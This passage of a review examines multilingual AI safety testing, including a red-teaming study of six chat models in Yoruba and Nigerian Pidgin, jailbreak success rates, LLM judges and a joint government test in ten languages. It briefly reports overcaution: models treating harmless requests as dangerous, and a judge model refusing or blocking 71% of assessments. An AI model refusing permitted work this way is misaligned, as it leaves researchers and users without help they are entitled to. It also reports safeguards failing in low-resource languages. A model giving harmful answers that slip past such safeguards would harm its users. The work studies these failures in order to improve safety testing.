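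Yong and colleagues describe Vicuna's average as high, but it is the lowest of the four models, so anyone choosing by average would have avoided it. ChatGPT and PaLM-2 better illustrate how the average and the worst case can favor different models, since ChatGPT has the better average but PaLM-2 has the better worst case.

Llama-2 has no scores for Arabic or Bengali, so its average covers only eight languages. On those eight, Vicuna averages 78.9 and ranks ahead of Llama-2. A model can therefore look safer because nobody tested it in the languages where it might have done badly.

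The worst-case score is even more sensitive to this. Adding a language can lower it but never raise it, so a developer who tests 40 languages will tend to look worse than one who tests 5. The score can also depend on one small or badly translated set of prompts. The obvious remedy is to publish the score for every language, which is already fairly common. When Mustafa and Wu graded the 27 safety benchmarks from 0 to 2 on nine aspects of their design, reporting by language had the highest average, at 1.44. The grades are rough, though. On a sample that both scored, they gave the same grade only 51% of the time.

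Newer results show differences between languages as large as Vicuna's, which an average score would hide. Mustafa and Wu cite RabakBench, a Singaporean test of filters for harmful messages. It scores them by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a filter catches harmful messages without raising false alarms. The WildGuard filter scored 78.89 on Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, and 2.32 on Tamil. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 66.50 on Singlish and 0.06 on Chinese.

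*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) reports that safety verdicts on the same prompts agreed across 12 South Asian languages only 12.8% of the time. The disagreement is probably less severe than it sounds. If the figure counts only prompts on which all 12 languages agree, it could arise even if each language independently matched the usual verdict 84% of the time, because 0.84 to the 12th power is about 0.12. The share of safe answers in each language is easier to interpret, and it also varied considerably.

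A per-language report should include how often a model refuses harmless requests as well as how often it gives harmful answers, since a model that refused everything in Thai would score perfectly on harmlessness. According to Mustafa and Wu, on the LinguaSafe benchmark Claude was less likely to give harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English, but more likely to treat harmless requests as dangerous. Only five of the 27 safety benchmarks systematically measured the second kind of error.

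### What developers disclose

Yong and colleagues also checked what companies report about their own models. Among the top models on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, they found 24 with a system report, a document describing how the developer built and tested the model. Twenty of the 24 models supported a wide range of languages, but only five reports described safety training and red-teaming in several languages.

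This count includes only what developers disclosed, and some of the other developers may have tested more than they published. It also combines training and testing. The low number matters either way, because a user in Kano can't rely on unpublished tests.

More recent evidence comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Its brief, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), states that safety training rarely happens outside English and, where it does, covers a handful of high-resource languages. It adds that tests for cyberattack risks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons risks are especially concentrated in English. The forum's members do this training, so the brief's description deserves some weight, though it gives no figures for individual companies.

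The forum advises developers to report results separately by language, dialect or script, type of harm and amount of disagreement between raters, instead of combining them into one score. It also wants common disclosure norms. Developers have a good reason to keep the most dangerous prompts secret, since a leaked prompt can contain useful technical detail, but that reason doesn't apply to the names of the languages tested. Keeping those names secret probably protects little, because attackers who don't know which languages were left untested can easily try a few. It also leaves ordinary speakers not knowing whether their language was tested.

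### What the count can say about causes

Yong and colleagues recorded languages, topics and venues, but not where the papers' authors worked, what they could spend or what hardware they had. Their count is therefore compatible with the double bind but can't be used to test it.

The double bind is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Chinese also lags behind English and is short of neither data nor compute. Part of the gap may come from the choice of venues surveyed, if researchers in China publish their Chinese-language work elsewhere. Incentives may also contribute, since English test sets are ready to use and a new method is easier to compare with older ones if everyone tests in English. Yong and colleagues also suggest that reviewers may prefer multilingual papers to papers on one non-English language, but they could not check this because they saw only published papers.

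Researchers who work on Hausa face the same pressures, on top of any shortage of data or compute, so the gap between English and Hausa is a poor measure of the double bind. The gap between Chinese and Hausa would be a better one, because it excludes much of what holds back research on every language except English. Even that gap may be large. The languages labelled on Yong and colleagues' chart include Swahili, Zulu and Afrikaans, but not Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo.

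If a lack of data were the whole problem, safety tests and tests of ordinary ability should be equally rare in low-resource languages. Mustafa and Wu found that low-resource languages were the focus of 9 of the 10 ability benchmarks they examined, compared with 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks. However, they chose the ten ability benchmarks as examples of good method, so the contrast may just reflect their selection. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), an audit of 51 benchmarks and 219 languages, suggests a more general shortage of tests. It found that low-resource languages typically have tests for one to three kinds of task, compared with 14 for high-resource languages.

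Mustafa and Wu put more emphasis on institutions. They distinguish between shortages of data, of tests, and of organisations able to build tests. The languages with the most safety tests written by native speakers, such as Arabic, Indonesian and Bengali, tend to be those that some institution has invested in. Singapore's government has funded benchmarks that handle the local mixture of languages. Building AfriHate took more than 20 institutions and a grant from the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets.

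AfriHate is the most informative of these examples because several of its languages are probably in the double bind. Its builders overcame the shortage of data by paying for it and organising many people, and there is little sign that compute was the main obstacle. However, collecting hate speech is a different task from testing how a chat model responds to harmful requests, and a project backed by 20 institutions is weak evidence of what a small team can do.

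## Testing six models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

Most teams that study African languages are far smaller than the one behind AfriHate. Ten researchers, four of them at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Cameroon, tested how six chat models respond to harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. They published the study, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues), in October 2026.

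Yoruba has around 42 million speakers in Nigeria, Benin and Togo. Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that mixes English with Nigerian languages, is the most widely used language for everyday conversation in Nigeria. An earlier project, the Amplify Initiative, collected harmful prompts in Pidgin but did not test models with them.

### How the team built the test

The researchers wrote 400 English prompts, 100 for each of four kinds of harm: hate and abuse, harmful instructions, political manipulation, and cultural stereotypes. They adapted 172 from four published English test sets, replacing generic details with Nigerian institutions, ethnic groups and politics. The other 228 were new and covered local problems such as political rumours on WhatsApp. Each prompt was a single message with no role play or disguise, which made the test fairly easy for a model's safeguards. The set had no harmless requests,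 so it could not be used to test whether a model refuses too much.

A native linguist corrected a Google Translate draft of the Yoruba prompts. A native speaker translated the Pidgin prompts from scratch, because Pidgin has no standard spelling and mixes freely with English. Correcting the Yoruba draft was probably slow. In *TukaBench*, another test of harmful requests (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), translators needed four to six minutes to correct each machine-translated prompt, which would come to 27 to 40 hours for 400 prompts. *TukaBench* avoided Google Translate for Yoruba because the tool does not reliably keep the accent marks, which matter in a tonal language.

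The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, and Cohere's Aya 101. Only Aya 101's developers had set out to cover African languages, including Yoruba.

Two native speakers per language then answered three yes/no questions about each response:

- Is it harmful, by the written rules for that kind of harm?
- Is it helpful, meaning that it engages with the request, whether or not it does harm?
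- Does it show that the model understood the prompt? (A reply in English could count.)

Software flagged likely refusals by keyword and people confirmed them. Where the two annotators disagreed, one of the researchers decided.

### What the scoring cost

Six models and 1,200 prompts give 7,200 responses. Scoring all of them would take

7,200 × 2 annotators × 3 questions = 43,200 judgements

or 360 hours at half a minute each. The published results use a sample of 30%, or 2,160 responses, which needed 12,960 judgements and about 108 hours. For each annotator, sampling meant 18 hours of reading abusive and dangerous text instead of 60.

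Anyanwu and colleagues also write that the annotators scored every response, but their figures suggest otherwise. The total number of disagreements settled, 341, is the same as the number in the sample.

*TukaBench* paid freelance native speakers $0.20 for each response they labelled and $0.50 for each prompt they translated or corrected. As a rough estimate at those rates, having two people label the sample would cost $864, and labelling everything would cost $2,880. Translating 800 prompts would add $400. These estimates are probably low, because the *TukaBench* annotators gave each response one label instead of answering three questions.

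Scoring only a sample of the responses was reasonable, because scoring all of them would have taken more than three times the work but cut the margin of error by a little less than half.

### What the measures count

Besides the rates of attack success, comprehension and helpfulness, Anyanwu and colleagues calculated three others:

refusal rate = refused / all prompts

harmful content rate = harmful / (all prompts − refused)

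cross-lingual safety gap = attack success rate in the language − attack success rate in English

A positive gap means that a model gave harmful responses more often in Yoruba or Pidgin than in English. A negative gap could mean that the model was safer in those languages or that it did not understand the prompts.

These are the main results, in per cent, with the attack success rate in the "Harmful" column:

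| Model | Language | Refused | Harmful | Helpful | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | English | 47 | 18 | 33 | 50 |
| | Yoruba | 1 | 41 | 57 | 72 |
| | Pidgin | 37 | 23 | 39 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 69 | 13 | 48 | 98 |
| | Yoruba | 55 | 6 | 32 | 92 |
| | Pidgin | 67 | 12 | 29 | 98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | English | 38 | 16 | 36 | 74 |
| | Yoruba | 0 | 31 | 20 | 31 |
| | Pidgin | 36 | 31 | 50 | 68 |
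| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 21 | 34 | 43 | 82 |
| | Yoruba | 0 | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| | Pidgin | 8 | 46 | 39 | 50 |
| Qwen3 32B | English | 34 | 13 | 34 | 99 |
| | Yoruba | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| | Pidgin | 27 | 28 | 69 | 87 |
| Aya 101 | English | 5 | 60 | 52 | 68 |
| | Yoruba | 0 | 25 | 22 | 28 |
| | Pidgin | 4 | 48 | 43 | 52 |

Every model except Gemini almost stopped refusing in Yoruba. The paper's abstract contrasts refusal rates of up to 69% in English with rates as low as 0% in Yoruba, but these two figures come from different models. The largest drop for a single model was from 47% to 1%, for GPT-4o mini.

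Models that refused less often did not always produce harmful answers more often. Compared with English, attack success rose for four of the six models in Pidgin but only two in Yoruba, so the abstract's claim that it rose for most models in the Nigerian languages holds only for Pidgin. The attack success rate averaged 26% in English, 31% in Pidgin and 19% in Yoruba. Judged by those averages alone, the models would seem safest in Yoruba.

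### Incomprehension that looks like safety

Qwen3 32B had the lowest attack success rate in the study, 1% in Yoruba, but it understood only 8% of the Yoruba prompts. Even if it had given a harmful answer to every prompt it understood, its attack success rate would have been only about 8%. In English, where it understood nearly every prompt, its attack success rate was 13%.

Some failures were complete, with Llama 3.1 8B repeating the Yoruba prompt word for word and Aya 101 repeating a greeting over and over. Such responses can lower the attack success rate even though they aren't refusals, because they don't help anyone do harm.

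Across all six models, comprehension and attack success in Yoruba are only weakly correlated, at 0.25. Without Gemini, the correlation rises to about 0.90, meaning that the models that understood more Yoruba tended to give harmful responses more often. Five models are too few to prove much, but the pattern suggests that harm from models like these could rise as their Yoruba improves, unless their developers also improve the safeguards.

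Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, gave 500 harmful Hausa prompts to a small Qwen model with no extra safety training. They counted 100% of its responses as refusals but 96.2% of those refusals as low quality, and the printed examples are mostly garbled text that never declines anything. The Yoruba study didn't count nonsense as a refusal, so two Qwen models that failed in much the same way got refusal rates of 100% in Hausa and 1% in Yoruba. Refusal rates from different studies can't be compared unless the researchers treated gibberish the same way.

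*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) measured how much of an apparent improvement in safety comes from failed answers. Across four small models, the average share of harmful responses was 64.3% in English and 52.7% in four lower-resource languages. Refusals stayed near 25%. The share of answers that failed to address the task was 8.2% in English and 22.0% in the other languages, an increase large enough to account for the whole drop in harmful responses.

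GPT-4o mini had a different problem, which improving its Yoruba alone would probably not fix. It understood 72% of the Yoruba prompts, refused 1%, and gave harmful responses to 41%. It plainly understood many requests that it should have declined, which fits the pattern in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*.

### Gemini 2.0 Flash, the exception

Gemini understood 92% of the Yoruba prompts and 98% of the Pidgin ones, and its attack success rate was no higher in either than in English. It refused less often in Yoruba than in English (55% against 69%), but when it didn't refuse, only 13% of its Yoruba responses were harmful, compared with 41% in English. So a model can understand Yoruba well and be about as safe in it as in English. Anyanwu and colleagues say they can't tell which part of Gemini's training made the difference.

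Gemini also came out well ahead in a test of cultural knowledge in Igbo, another Nigerian language. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) had people score answers out of 8. When the prompts switched to Igbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash's average rose from 3.6 to 4.4, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 3.0 to 0.7.

An earlier study seems to point the other way. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that it refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English and 55% in Yoruba. There are several reasons to be careful with this result:

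- There were only 14 prompts per language, so the Yoruba figure has a margin of error of about 26 points.
- The English prompts were blunt, while the Yoruba ones used a cultural framing, so the gap mixes the effect of language with the effect of wording.
- Software identified refusals mainly by looking for English phrases, and could miss a refusal written in Yoruba.
- Every other response counted as compliance, including any that were harmless or off topic.

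Gemini 2.0 Flash also refused 55% of prompts in Yoruba, and human annotators found that few of its other responses did any harm.

### How certain the gaps are

The sample has about 120 responses for each model in each language. For the difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

GPT-4o mini went from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. With n = 120, the margin is about 11 points, so the true rise could be anywhere from 12 to 34 points. The same calculation for every model gives the following gaps, in percentage points:

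| Model | Yoruba − English | Pidgin − English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +23 ± 11 | +5 ± 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +15 ± 11 | +15 ± 11 |
| Qwen3 32B | −12 ± 6 | +15 ± 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −23 ± 10 | +12 ± 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −7 ± 7 | −1 ± 8 |
| Aya 101 | −35 ± 12 | −12 ± 13 |

Only two of the four increases in Pidgin are clearly larger than chance would produce. The increase for Llama 3.1 8B is borderline, and the one for GPT-4o mini could easily be noise.

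These margins are calculated as if the English and Yoruba samples were unrelated. They would probably be narrower if the researchers drew the same prompts in each language and compared them in pairs. They would also shrink by about a sixth if they only had to cover these 400 prompts, not harmful requests in general.

The sample has only about 30 responses for each combination of model, language and kind of harm. With so few responses, a rise from 18% to 41% would have a margin of error of 22 points, nearly as large as the rise. Anyanwu and colleagues sensibly combine all six models when they report on each kind of harm.

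The annotators were consistent. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.64 to 1.00, above the researchers' minimum of 0.60. The perfect scores for refusals are weaker evidence of consistency, because annotators were confirming flags that software had already placed. Agreement on the three questions was highest in Yoruba, where annotators disagreed on 2.5% to 3.6% of responses. That may be because so many Yoruba responses were gibberish, which is easy to score.

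### Results that look odd

GPT-4o mini's higher score for understanding Yoruba (72%) than English (50%) in the table is almost certainly an effect of how annotators scored refusals. The model refused 47% of the English prompts, and 47% and 50% add up to nearly 100%. If annotators marked refusals as "not understood", perhaps because a short stock refusal shows no sign of understanding, then the model understood about 94% of the prompts it didn't refuse in English, 87% in Pidgin and 73% in Yoruba, which is the expected order.

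Gemini refused 69% of the English prompts but still has a comprehension rate of 98%, so nearly all its refusals counted as understanding the prompt. Its refusals must have been scored differently from other models' refusals, and the reason may be that Gemini explained them more fully. This makes comprehension rates hard to compare between models that refuse a lot. The problem is smaller in Yoruba, where five of the six models refused almost nothing.

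Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, gave harmful Yoruba responses that mostly did not answer the question. Of its roughly 120 Yoruba responses, about 13 were harmful, but only about 10 showed understanding and about 4 engaged with the request. The most likely explanation is that the model often repeats prompts. If a prompt contains a slur or a stereotype, a response that copies it does too, and the hate speech rules count that as harmful. Llama 3.3 70B has a milder form of the same problem, with 31% of its Yoruba responses harmful but only 20% helpful.

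Incomprehension can therefore raise the attack success rate as well as lower it. This also means that dividing one column by the other does not give the share of understood prompts that drew harmful responses, since the result for Llama 3.1 8B would be more than 100%. Calculating that share requires the labels for each response, which the team plans to release.

The helpfulness scores also contradict the guidelines, under which every refusal scores zero for helpfulness. Gemini refused 69% of the English prompts, so at most 31% of its English responses could be helpful, but the table lists 48%. The annotators may have given credit to refusals that offered a safe alternative. They also disagreed most on English helpfulness, at 9.6% of responses, so it is best not to rely on those scores.

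### Stereotypes account for most of the rise in Pidgin

Combining the six models gives about 180 responses for each kind of harm in each language. These are the attack success rates, with refusal rates in brackets, in per cent:

| Kind of harm | English | Yoruba | Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural stereotypes | 26 (18) | 26 (4) | 44 (9) |
| Harmful instructions | 27 (52) | 12 (12) | 27 (52) |
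| Hate and abuse | 22 (33) | 21 (9) | 27 (27) |
| Political manipulation | 29 (40) | 17 (12) | 27 (32) |

Anyanwu and colleagues overstate their results for Pidgin when they conclude that safety learned from English data does not transfer to Yoruba or Pidgin. On harmful instructions, the models' rates of refusal and of harmful answers were exactly the same in Pidgin as in English. Stereotypes account for more than four-fifths of the average rise in attack success in Pidgin.

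Stereotypes are also the hardest of the four to define. The scoring rules count overly positive generalisations about a group as well as negative ones. The researchers describe every prompt as openly harmful, but one of their published examples reads like an ordinary question about what people believe about a religious group. Answering such a question badly is still a failure, but a different kind from giving dangerous instructions.

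Models understood Pidgin better than Yoruba, probably because Pidgin shares many words with English. GPT-4o mini is an exception in the main table, but not after the correction for refusals. Pidgin has even less language technology than Yoruba, so a shortage of resources does not always mean that models understand a language poorly.

Aya 101 did badly even though its training included Yoruba. It understood 28% of the Yoruba prompts, and Anyanwu and colleagues suggest that each of its 101 languages had too small a share of the training data. It also gave harmful responses to 60% of the English prompts, the highest rate of any model. Because its safeguards were weak even in English, it is a poor test of whether training on a language helps safety carry over to that language.

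### What the team could not afford

The researchers blame money, hardware and a lack of annotators for some of the study's limits, but not for all of them:

| Limit | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Only six models, one of them built with African languages in mind | Cost of model access and too few graphics processors for larger open models |
| Yoruba prompts that began as machine translations | Too few qualified annotators |
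| Two annotators per language, with researchers settling disagreements | Too few qualified annotators |
| Only 30% of responses in the results | None |
| Only two Nigerian languages, and only single messages | None |

Both halves of the double bind appear in this list. Lack of compute limited how many models the team could test, and lack of annotators limited how precisely it could measure them. Free compute alone would have been of limited help, because each extra model adds 360 responses to a 30% sample, which means 2,160 judgements and 18 hours of annotation work.

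The shortage of annotators may be partly due to a shortage of money. Akinode and colleagues found five Yoruba speakers through the freelance site Upwork, two to translate and three to label responses. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a test in ten African languages, had three annotators and a coordinator for each language, with support from the Lacuna Fund and Google's charity. Even with that funding, the project tested refusals in only some of its models because automated and human grading cost too much.

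### Newer models

All six models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and many people had switched to newer ones by the time the study appeared. Newer models do better in Yoruba. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label responses to 50 Yoruba prompts as refused, harmful or "deflected", meaning that the answer was off-target or the model seemed not to understand. GPT-4o, the larger version of GPT-4o mini, refused 8%, gave harmful responses to 48% and deflected 44%. The newer GPT-5.2 refused 52%, gave harmful responses to 28% and deflected 20%.

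They also tested more models on 100 translated prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. In per cent:

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Yoruba | Deflected, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 20 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 8 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 8 | 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 58 | 22 |

Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap model. It scores as well in English as the much larger Opus, so an English test would give no warning of how it behaves in Yoruba. People with little money are also more likely to use a cheap model.

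These figures depend on an unreliable judge, though. In Yoruba, GPT-4.1 matched the human majority label only 61% of the time. Two newer judges, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5, matched it 67% and 69% of the time.

*AfriGuard* tested more recent models. Its judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how well each model handled risk, from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 96.7 across the ten African languages, compared with 98.8 in English. Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged 82.7, compared with 87.8 in English. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the six older models, averaged 32.2, compared with 76.0 in English. The gap between languages has nearly closed for the best model but remains large for Llama, a small open model. However, the ten-language averages could hide a weak result in Yoruba, and the judge comes from the same company as the top model.

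Azime and colleagues also found many cases of what they call "incidental non-assistance", where a model's answer is harmless only because it is too poor to use. Their scoring doesn't count these answers as safe, so it avoids the problem with the Yoruba attack success rates.

Yoruba-speaking reviewers accepted 87% to 90% of the *AfriGuard* judge's labels, while agreement in *TukaBench* was only 61% to 69%. The *AfriGuard* judge is newer, but the review method probably contributed to the difference too. People tend to go along with an answer they are shown, and the *AfriGuard* reviewers were deciding whether to accept the judge's label, whereas the *TukaBench* annotators labelled the responses themselves.

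A model used as a judge in place of annotators may refuse to assess unsafe prompts. When Azime and colleagues tried Claude Fable 5 on unsafe prompts in African languages, 71% of its judgements failed or were blocked, compared with 36% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. They chose GPT-5.6 Sol largely because it almost never refused.

Neither *TukaBench* nor *AfriGuard* covers Pidgin. *Wazobia Eval* (2026) tests whether models understand emotion, sarcasm and culture in Pidgin, and *NaijaFacts* (2026) tests their knowledge of Nigeria in five languages, including Pidgin and Yoruba. *NaijaFacts* includes GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and finds that leading models' performance drops least in Pidgin and most in Yoruba, much as it did for the six older models. But it doesn't test how models respond to harmful requests, so it can't show whether the newer models still repeat stereotypes in Pidgin.

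## A joint government test in ten languages

The team that tested models in Yoruba and Pidgin was short of processors, model access and annotators. A network of government institutes has run a similar test with far more resources. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the exercise, with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They announced first results in February 2025 and released the full report that June. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account and lists 46 contributors. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, so they treat the scores as indicative.

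### How the institutes ran the test

The languages were English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts:

| Kind of harm | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 251 |
| Privacy | 148 |
| Intellectual property | 100 |
| Violent crime | 100 |
| Non-violent crime | 100 |

Four hundred of these came from AILuminate, a safety test built by MLCommons, an industry consortium. The jailbreak prompts came from Meta, and 48 privacy prompts came from AnswerCarefully, a Japanese dataset. The institutes translated the prompts partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations.

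Singapore then ran the tests in all ten languages on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The published scores are listed under "Model A" and "Model B", so readers can't tell which model is which. A third model served as an LLM-as-judge, and each institute had people label whether the responses in its own languages were acceptable and whether they were refusals. If a person and the judge disagreed, the person's label counted.

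A language with the full set of 699 prompts produced 1,398 responses and 2,796 labels, which is about 23 hours of work at half a minute per label. That is a small job for a government, but Canada used only 148 prompts for Cantonese and 248 for Farsi. Vij and colleagues count more than 6,000 newly translated prompts, which is consistent with the full set in nine languages. Given Canada's smaller sets, the institutes can have tested at most about 5,300 of them.

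### Safeguards by language and kind of harm

People judged an average of 85.1% of Model A's responses acceptable, and 73.7% of Model B's. Vij and colleagues report that every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. However, the headline figures may leave out languages with partial translations, which could include Farsi and Cantonese, so "every language" may not mean all ten.

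The results for particular languages are patchier, because each institute wrote its own chapter. Where two figures appear, they are for the two models:

| Language | Prompts without a jailbreak | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| French | Over 90% acceptable for both models | 8 to 10 points worse than English |
| Japanese | 80% and 93% acceptable on the AILuminate prompts | Attacks succeeded 64% and 33% of the time, against 26% and 23% in English |
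| Korean | – | 98 attacks worked only in Korean, 29 only in English |
| Kiswahili | – | About 50% acceptable for at least one model |
| Mandarin | – | 65% and 67% acceptable |
| Farsi | 21 of 496 responses unacceptable in Farsi but acceptable in English | Not tested |

In nearly every language, the models were weakest against jailbreaks, and they were usually strongest at protecting intellectual property. The Korean result, a gap of about 14 points over 502 pairs of responses, is too lopsided to be chance. But the institutes put the system's instructions and the attack into one message, which may make attacks easier than they would be against a real product. That affects the absolute rates more than the comparison between languages. The mix of attacks also affects the results, since in French the models handled over 90% of one type safely and only 20% of another.

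Kiswahili had some of the largest differences between the two models, up to 31 points in a single category. These differences would be more useful to someone choosing a model for Kenya than the average gap with English.

Unexpectedly, English scored worse than the best other language on privacy, by about 8 points for Model A and 14 points for Model B. This may be partly because models answering in English often gave a warning and then helped anyway. Models may also have scored higher in other languages because they misread questions about a named person and so couldn't reveal anything about them. Canada's Telugu annotator found that many responses counted as harmless only because they had nothing to do with the prompt.

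Qwen looked safe in Yoruba for the same reason. The joint test used a "not applicable" label for odd cases, but its published results don't include a comprehension rate, so readers can't tell how much poor comprehension affected the scores.

The models also often answered in the wrong language. One answered over 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. In Cantonese, one model answered half the prompts entirely in English and another 42% in Mandarin. Answers in the wrong language are failures for the user, and they also mean the Telugu and Cantonese scores partly measure how safely the models respond in English and Mandarin.

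### How often the judge and people disagreed

| Language | Institute that labelled it | Annotators, where reported | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Japan | – | 18.9% |
| Telugu | Canada | 1 | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | Australia | – | 10.6% |
| Farsi | Canada | 1 | 8.9% |
| French | France | – | 8.3% |
| Korean | South Korea | 4 | 6.7% |
| Cantonese | Canada | 1 | 5% or less |
| English | Singapore | – | 5% or less |
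| Kiswahili | Kenya | – | 5% or less |
| Malay | Singapore | – | 5% or less |

A low rate of disagreement does not make a judge good at finding harm. Japan published full counts for the 800 responses to the AILuminate prompts, which show why:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 400 | 400 |
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, caught by the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable responses wrongly marked unacceptable | 0 | 0 |

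The judge and the annotators disagreed on whether a response was acceptable only 7.4% of the time, but the judge missed 59 of the 111 unacceptable responses. The disagreement rate was low because they agreed on the many harmless responses. Cohen's kappa works out to about 0.60, the minimum that the Nigerian team required of its human annotators.

The judge would have rated 90% of Model 1's responses acceptable, while people rated 80% acceptable. That ten-point error is about as large as the gap between languages that the test was meant to measure. The judge still ranked the two models correctly, and it never marked a response unacceptable when people had found it acceptable. Japan reasonably concluded that the judge shows promise for screening. In a case like this, a team could trust its "unacceptable" labels, but someone would still have to read the responses it passed.

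### How an automated judge fails

The judge's most common error was to treat an opening warning as enough, even when the model then gave harmful help. It had little to do with language and also occurred in English.

Other errors occurred because the judge handled the language poorly. In Farsi it missed refusals unless they came at the very start of the response. In Kiswahili it labeled a response beginning with the words for "Sorry, I can't" as a non-refusal. In Malay it failed to flag invented facts, including a button that doesn't exist.

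The judge also missed cultural meaning. It passed a Farsi response that declined to give out state secrets but then suggested sharing such information through a messaging app popular with Farsi speakers. It also ruled that a story about a man defending his town with illegal ammunition endorsed illegal weapons when the man had an Afghan name, but not when he was called Caleb. Canada's annotators present this as bias. It may be, but a single pair of stories in two different languages can't show that the name made the difference.

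Grading instructions can also fail in translation. For each jailbreak prompt, the judge checked whether the response met a specific condition, such as mentioning "backpropagation", a method for training neural networks. A Malay response discussed related ideas without using the word, and the judge did not flag it. South Korea found similar cases where the judge applied the condition too literally. A condition that works for English responses may need rewriting for each language, which adds work for speakers who are already hard to find.

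### Why Japanese came out worst

In *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (February 2025), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes linked the judge's errors especially to languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi, and called for more investment in data. The full figures don't fit that explanation well. Japanese, one of the best-resourced languages in the world, had the most disagreement. Mandarin had more than Farsi, and Kiswahili was among the four languages with the least.

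Politeness may explain part of the Japanese result. On the AILuminate prompts, people and the judge disagreed about 218 responses. In 159 of them, the response was acceptable but the judge failed to recognise it as a refusal. Vij and colleagues note that responses in Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi tend not to include a blunt "no". A judge that relies on a blunt "no" to identify refusals will miss many of them, even if it was trained on a lot of Japanese text.

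It isn't clear how much these missed refusals contribute to the 18.9%. The headline rates probably combine disagreement on acceptability and on refusals, since France reports 3% for the first, 8% for the second and a headline figure of 8.3%. Vij and colleagues say that jailbreak prompts caused the most disagreement in every non-English language that had them. Missed refusals and jailbreak prompts could both cause disagreement without a shortage of Japanese data.

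The low disagreement rates are also open to doubt. According to Japan's chapter, annotators could see the judge's verdict and the model's name while they worked. As with *AfriGuard*, people may accept a label they are shown. So 5% disagreement in Kiswahili could mean that the judge was good or that the annotators deferred to it, and a high rate could just mean that annotators checked more carefully.

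The Telugu results fit the limited-data explanation better. Canada's annotator describes disfluent text, mistranslated prompts and responses full of unrelated material. The judge disagreed with the annotator 15% of the time, even though many of the responses were in English. But that figure depends on one person's judgement.

### What institutional money bought

The exercise used the same prompts and models in all ten languages, so researchers can compare languages in a way that ten separate national tests would not allow. The institutes published the prompts and the testing software, so another team can reuse them. Japan and Australia repeated the test in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems.

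The joint test did not examine each language in much depth. Farsi and Telugu each had one annotator, while the Nigerian team had two for each language and published its kappa scores. One annotator is too few, since South Korea's four reviewers often disagreed with each other and sometimes changed their own minds on a second reading. The test scores also come from a single run per language, although Singapore's repeated runs in English and Japanese were fairly consistent.

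The prompts were translations and had problems common in translation. One English prompt was a request to forge handwriting, but the Malay version used a more neutral word for copying, which changed the request slightly. Another prompt was written as if T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* were still under copyright, but the copyright had expired in Canada, where the Cantonese annotator worked.

Vij and colleagues don't list a shortage of compute among their limitations. Even without that constraint, the institutes were short of careful translation and second opinions, which supports the view that people are the tighter limit for a test of this size. But the people needed may still exist. Telugu, the 18th most spoken language in the world, had one annotator because Canada was responsible for it and the network had no Indian member. Australia, by contrast, drew on five research organisations for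 its part.

Money did not give every participant the same role. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined who did what in the network's joint tests. Singapore ran the models, wrote the annotation guide and led the analysis, while Kenya, the only African member, labelled and analysed the Kiswahili responses. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the exercises, and they see this as a lack of control that more resources on the same terms would not fix. Kenya may also be unable to repeat the test when a new model appears. Canada did not run models either, so national income can't be the whole reason, and the records don't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted to run them.

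### Tests that start from local prompts

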